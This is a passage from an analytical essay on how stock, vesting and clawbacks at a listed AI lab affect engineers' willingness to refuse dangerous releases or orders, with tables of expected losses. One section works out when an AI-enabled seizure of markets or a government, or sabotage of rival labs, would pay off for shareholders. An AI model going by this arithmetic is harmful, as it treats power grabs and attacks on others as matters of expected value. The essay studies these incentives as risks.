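The 40% fall is a guess. According to MarketWatch's figures, Anthropic's shares lost 21% between their first trade and the end of the next day, without any halt. But investors seem to forgive short delays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company put off training a new base model while it strengthened its defences against theft of the weights. Anthropic disclosed this in its prospectus, and the shares still opened a third above the offer price. If a halt lowered the share price by only 10%, the engineer's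 price effect would be $16,500 instead of $66,000, which would hardly change her decision.

### Key people and mass refusal

For a person who can stop a release by herself, q is 1. With the same holdings as the ordinary engineer, her price effect is $6.6 million and her total expected loss is $13.6 million. Her expected loss is less than twice the engineer's, but she has a hundred times the influence. So if both think the model is equally dangerous, she has a much better reason to refuse.

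Few people are in that position. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose much of the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. A tester on that team cannot veto a release, but if her results are alarming enough, her q may be far above 1%.

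Sharma proposes that boards set aside money for a pause before they need one. Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer would work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and staff pay. If investors knew that the company could afford to wait, they would have less reason to sell. If the share price fell by 10% instead of 40%, the key person's price effect would be $1.65 million instead of $6.6 million.

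Mass refusal changes both q and f. Suppose 200 engineers refuse together, they have an even chance of forcing a halt, and the company can realistically dismiss only one in twenty of them.

| Who refuses | q | f | Price effect | Forfeiture effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 0.01 | 0.5 | $66,000 | $7.0 million | $7.1 million |
| A key person alone | 1 | 0.5 | $6.6 million | $7.0 million | $13.6 million |
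| 200 engineers together, each | 0.5 | 0.05 | $3.3 million | $0.7 million | $4.0 million |
| One more engineer who joins them | 0.01 | 0.05 | $66,000 | $0.7 million | $0.8 million |

The last two rows differ because her shares lose value in a forced halt whether or not she joins in. Joining adds only a little to the chance of a halt and puts her unvested stock at a small risk. The first few dozen people are the hardest to recruit because they face something close to the lone engineer's odds. Early signers of the 2023 staff letter had a financial reason to sign, since Altman's return would rescue the share sale. People organising a refusal to release a model would instead be asking colleagues to lower the value of their own shares.

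### Whether cash buys independence

The calculations so far treat a loss of $14 million as equally bad for everyone. Economists often assume instead that each doubling of a person's wealth does her the same amount of good. Under this assumption, called logarithmic utility, the harm from a loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wealth before the loss to wealth after it.

Imagine two engineers who each have $14 million of unvested stock. One also has $30 million in cash and the other has $1 million.

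ln(44 / 30) = 0.38

ln(15 / 1) = 2.71

The same loss is about seven times as bad for the engineer with less cash. If each faces a 50% chance of losing their unvested stock, the richer engineer would pay up to $7.7 million to remove the risk, and the poorer one would pay up to $11.1 million, almost three quarters of everything she has.

The case for letting staff turn their stock into cash is that an engineer with enough to live on for the rest of her life can refuse an order, or report it, without risking her family's future. She can also leave. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many would.

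The factor of seven is probably too high, because it leaves out future pay. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives that figure as the company's monthly spending per employee, though it may include stock. An engineer with $1 million in savings is not poor if other companies would compete to hire her. If both engineers could earn another $3 million elsewhere, the harms become 0.35 and 1.50, so the poorer engineer's loss is about four times as bad.

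Logarithmic utility also describes some people badly. An engineer who plans to spend her last $10 million on malaria nets may think it would do as much good as her first $10 million. Losing $14 million would then matter to her about as much if she had $30 million in the bank as if she had $1 million, so having more cash would make her little more independent.

The main counterargument is that large sums attract people to the lab who care about large sums, and unvested stock keeps them there. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August that Amodei, too, feared people were joining for the wrong reasons. Interviewers had begun asking candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). After the listing, Amodei was asking new hires to tell rival companies why they had turned them down (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic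 CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

An interview question is a weak filter because a candidate who wants the money can easily guess the right answer. Anthropic would learn more by offering each candidate a choice between the usual package and one with much less stock. Some people would take less stock because they dislike risk, but hardly anyone would take less in order to get rich.

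Wealth can also change who stays at a lab. A lab might have 1,000 engineers, of whom 300 would refuse a dangerous order whatever the consequences for themselves. After the lab goes public, half of those 300 leave to do something they find more worthwhile, and so do a tenth of the others. That leaves 780 engineers, and the share who would refuse drops from 30% to 19%, even though each remaining engineer may be freer to refuse than before.

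Which argument matters more will probably depend on how soon the order comes. A lab that faces a decisive action next month has to rely on its current staff, and those with cash will find it easier to say no. In five years, most of the staff could be people who joined after the stock became famous.

### When equity favours action

In the other two kinds of decisive action, halting rivals and using a lead to gain power, success would probably raise the share price, so d becomes the rise that an engineer's refusal might prevent. The forfeiture effect stays the same.

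Suppose a lab's leaders want to use its models to seize control of markets or a government, and success would make the company ten times as valuable. The engineer's $16.5 million of vested shares would gain $148.5 million. If the plan depends on her and she is sure it would work, she gives up that gain by refusing, which is over twenty times what she would lose by causing a halt. The possible gain from a power grab has no upper limit, so it can far exceed the $16.5 million that her shares could lose at most in a halt.

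Fear of failure offsets some of this. If failure would make her shares worthless, the plan still raises her expected wealth unless the chance of failure is above 90%. Expected wealth overstates the temptation for most people, because the first few million dollars matter far more to them than the last hundred million. Under logarithmic utility, which reflects this, she would accept up to a 69% chance of failure if she had $13.5 million in cash to fall back on.

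Sabotaging rivals is a worse bet. If it worked, it might raise the lab's value by half, since customers would have no alternative. If investigators traced the attack, lawsuits and prosecutions might destroy 90% of the lab's value. Shareholders therefore gain on average only if the chance of being caught is below 36%. An engineer who carried out the attack could also go to prison, which should worry her more than the value of her shares.

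The same reasoning can favour a halt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of possible harm to people and costly consequences for the business. If a disaster after release would wipe out 90% of a lab's value and a halt would wipe out 40%, a shareholder would expect to lose less from the halt if she thought the chance of disaster was above 44%. Most people would want to stop a release at a far lower risk.

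Shareholders can tolerate so much risk because they lose only what they own. A disaster that did $3 trillion of damage would bankrupt Anthropic and make its shares worthless, and so would one that did $30 trillion. The company's filing also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Such a catastrophe could also wipe out the engineer's cash and retirement savings. The risk of a general market collapse gives her a financial reason for restraint even if she has sold all her shares in her lab.

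If the leaders themselves order a halt and she disagrees, refusing to carry it out might save her $6.6 million, but she would lose an average of $7 million in unvested stock. Even a key person who was certain to prevent the halt would therefore lose slightly by refusing alone. If 200 engineers resist together and each has a one-in-twenty risk of dismissal, the average loss is only $0.7 million each, and resisting pays off if it has more than an 11% chance of reversing the order. Leaders who order a costly halt should therefore worry more about a petition than about individual objectors.

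### Four changes to the contract

The formula assumes the company cannot take back vested stock, but a contract like OpenAI's old one would allow it. If refusing an order carried a 10% risk that the company would cancel our engineer's vested shares, her expected loss would rise by about $1.6 million. A ban on clawbacks would remove that added loss but not the $7 million forfeiture effect. A lab could reduce the forfeiture effect by letting people it dismisses keep vesting for another year. If the engineer's $14 million in unvested stock vests evenly over four years, she would keep $3.5 million of it after a dismissal, and her expected loss would fall by $1.75 million.

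**Earlier sales.** If the engineer could sell 90% of her vested stock before the decision, a halt would cost her $1.2 million instead of $6.6 million. This matters for a key person and hardly at all for anyone else, although the extra cash also makes the forfeiture easier to bear. But staff may not sell even when they can. In Anthropic's tender offer, they sold less than the $6 billion of stock that investors wanted, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. To ensure that staff sold, a lab would have to sell part of each grant automatically as it vested.

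Earlier sales also have a drawback, because someone with plenty of cash has less to fear if the company collapses. If the engineer had sold 90% of her vested stock, she would accept an 86% chance that the grab for power fails, up from 69%, although she would also gain far less if it succeeded.

**Binding gifts.** Suppose she irrevocably gives away 80% of her remaining vested shares. A halt then costs her $1.3 million and the charity $5.3 million, and she may mind the charity's loss just as much. The gift removes the price effect only if the charity sells the shares and puts the money into something else, which a lock-up may prevent. The gift also leaves her with less money if the company fires her. Losing $14 million would then do her 0.61 of harm on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.38 if she had kept the shares.

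A share that carries a vote but no claim on profits gives its holder influence without adding to H or U. The trust's shares are the clearest example. They carried a very small financial claim in 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, but Anthropic had removed that claim by the time of its listing. Employees' Class E shares don't change the price effect, because staff keep their ordinary stock. Voting for a halt is safer than refusing to work on a release if the ballot is secret.

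Separating votes from money makes the biggest difference for founders. Lichtenberg points out that each of them could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. If the share price fell by 40%, a founder with $19.9 billion of stock would lose about $8 billion, but only $159 million if they had already given away 98%. That is still a lot of money, but they would have shown that they could part with over a hundred times as much.

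| Contract | One engineer alone | A key person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk of a clawback | $8.7 million | $14.6 million |
| No clawback (the original example) | $7.1 million | $13.6 million |
| No clawback, 90% of vested stock sold | $7.0 million | $8.2 million |
| No clawback, 80% of remaining shares given away | $7.0 million | $8.3 million |
| No clawback, votes without economic rights | $7.1 million | $13.6 million |

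A clawback adds less to the cost for the key person because the halt would already have reduced the value of her shares. For the ordinary engineer, no change in the table lowers the cost much below $7 million. A lab that wanted people like her to speak freely would have to protect their unvested stock.

### What the formula omits

The estimate of the key person's expected loss leaves out one purely financial item. If she causes a halt but keeps her job, her unvested stock also falls in price, which adds $2.8 million.

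A more serious problem is that the engineer has to estimate the danger herself, and her stake may influence the estimate. Suppose she would refuse to help if she thought the chance of a catastrophe was above 10%. With no shares, she would read the test results and put it at 12%. With $44 million at stake, she reads the same results a little more hopefully and puts it at 8%. She then helps with the release in good conscience, without comparing the danger with her savings. In Bénabou's model, her colleagues' optimism would push her estimate down further.

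Her employer also influences her beliefs. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article, describes how Amodei has established a set of shared beliefs among his staff through essays, long memos and talks twice a month. An engineer who has absorbed these beliefs might trust Amodei's judgment over her own. She might also be more alarmed by a dangerous test result than someone at another company would be, because her chief executive has spent years telling her to take such dangers seriously.

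Loyalty to colleagues could matter more to a key person than her own $6.6 million. A 40% fall in the share price would take about $93 billion off the stock that Anthropic's employees hold through options and units, or $17.5 million each on average, and she would have to face them at work the next day. Status could also influence her, though it is harder to quantify. For many researchers, working on the world's best model is the high point of a career, and they would give that up by refusing, even if they had no stock. But an engineer who refuses publicly and turns out to be right may become famous for it.

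Fear of rivals can outweigh every other consideration. If the engineer expects a less careful competitor to release an equally dangerous model within three months, a halt would delay the danger by three months at most, and she may decide that the delay is not worth $7 million or the damage to her own lab. She could be right about the competitor, but her shares give her a reason to believe it whether or not it is true.
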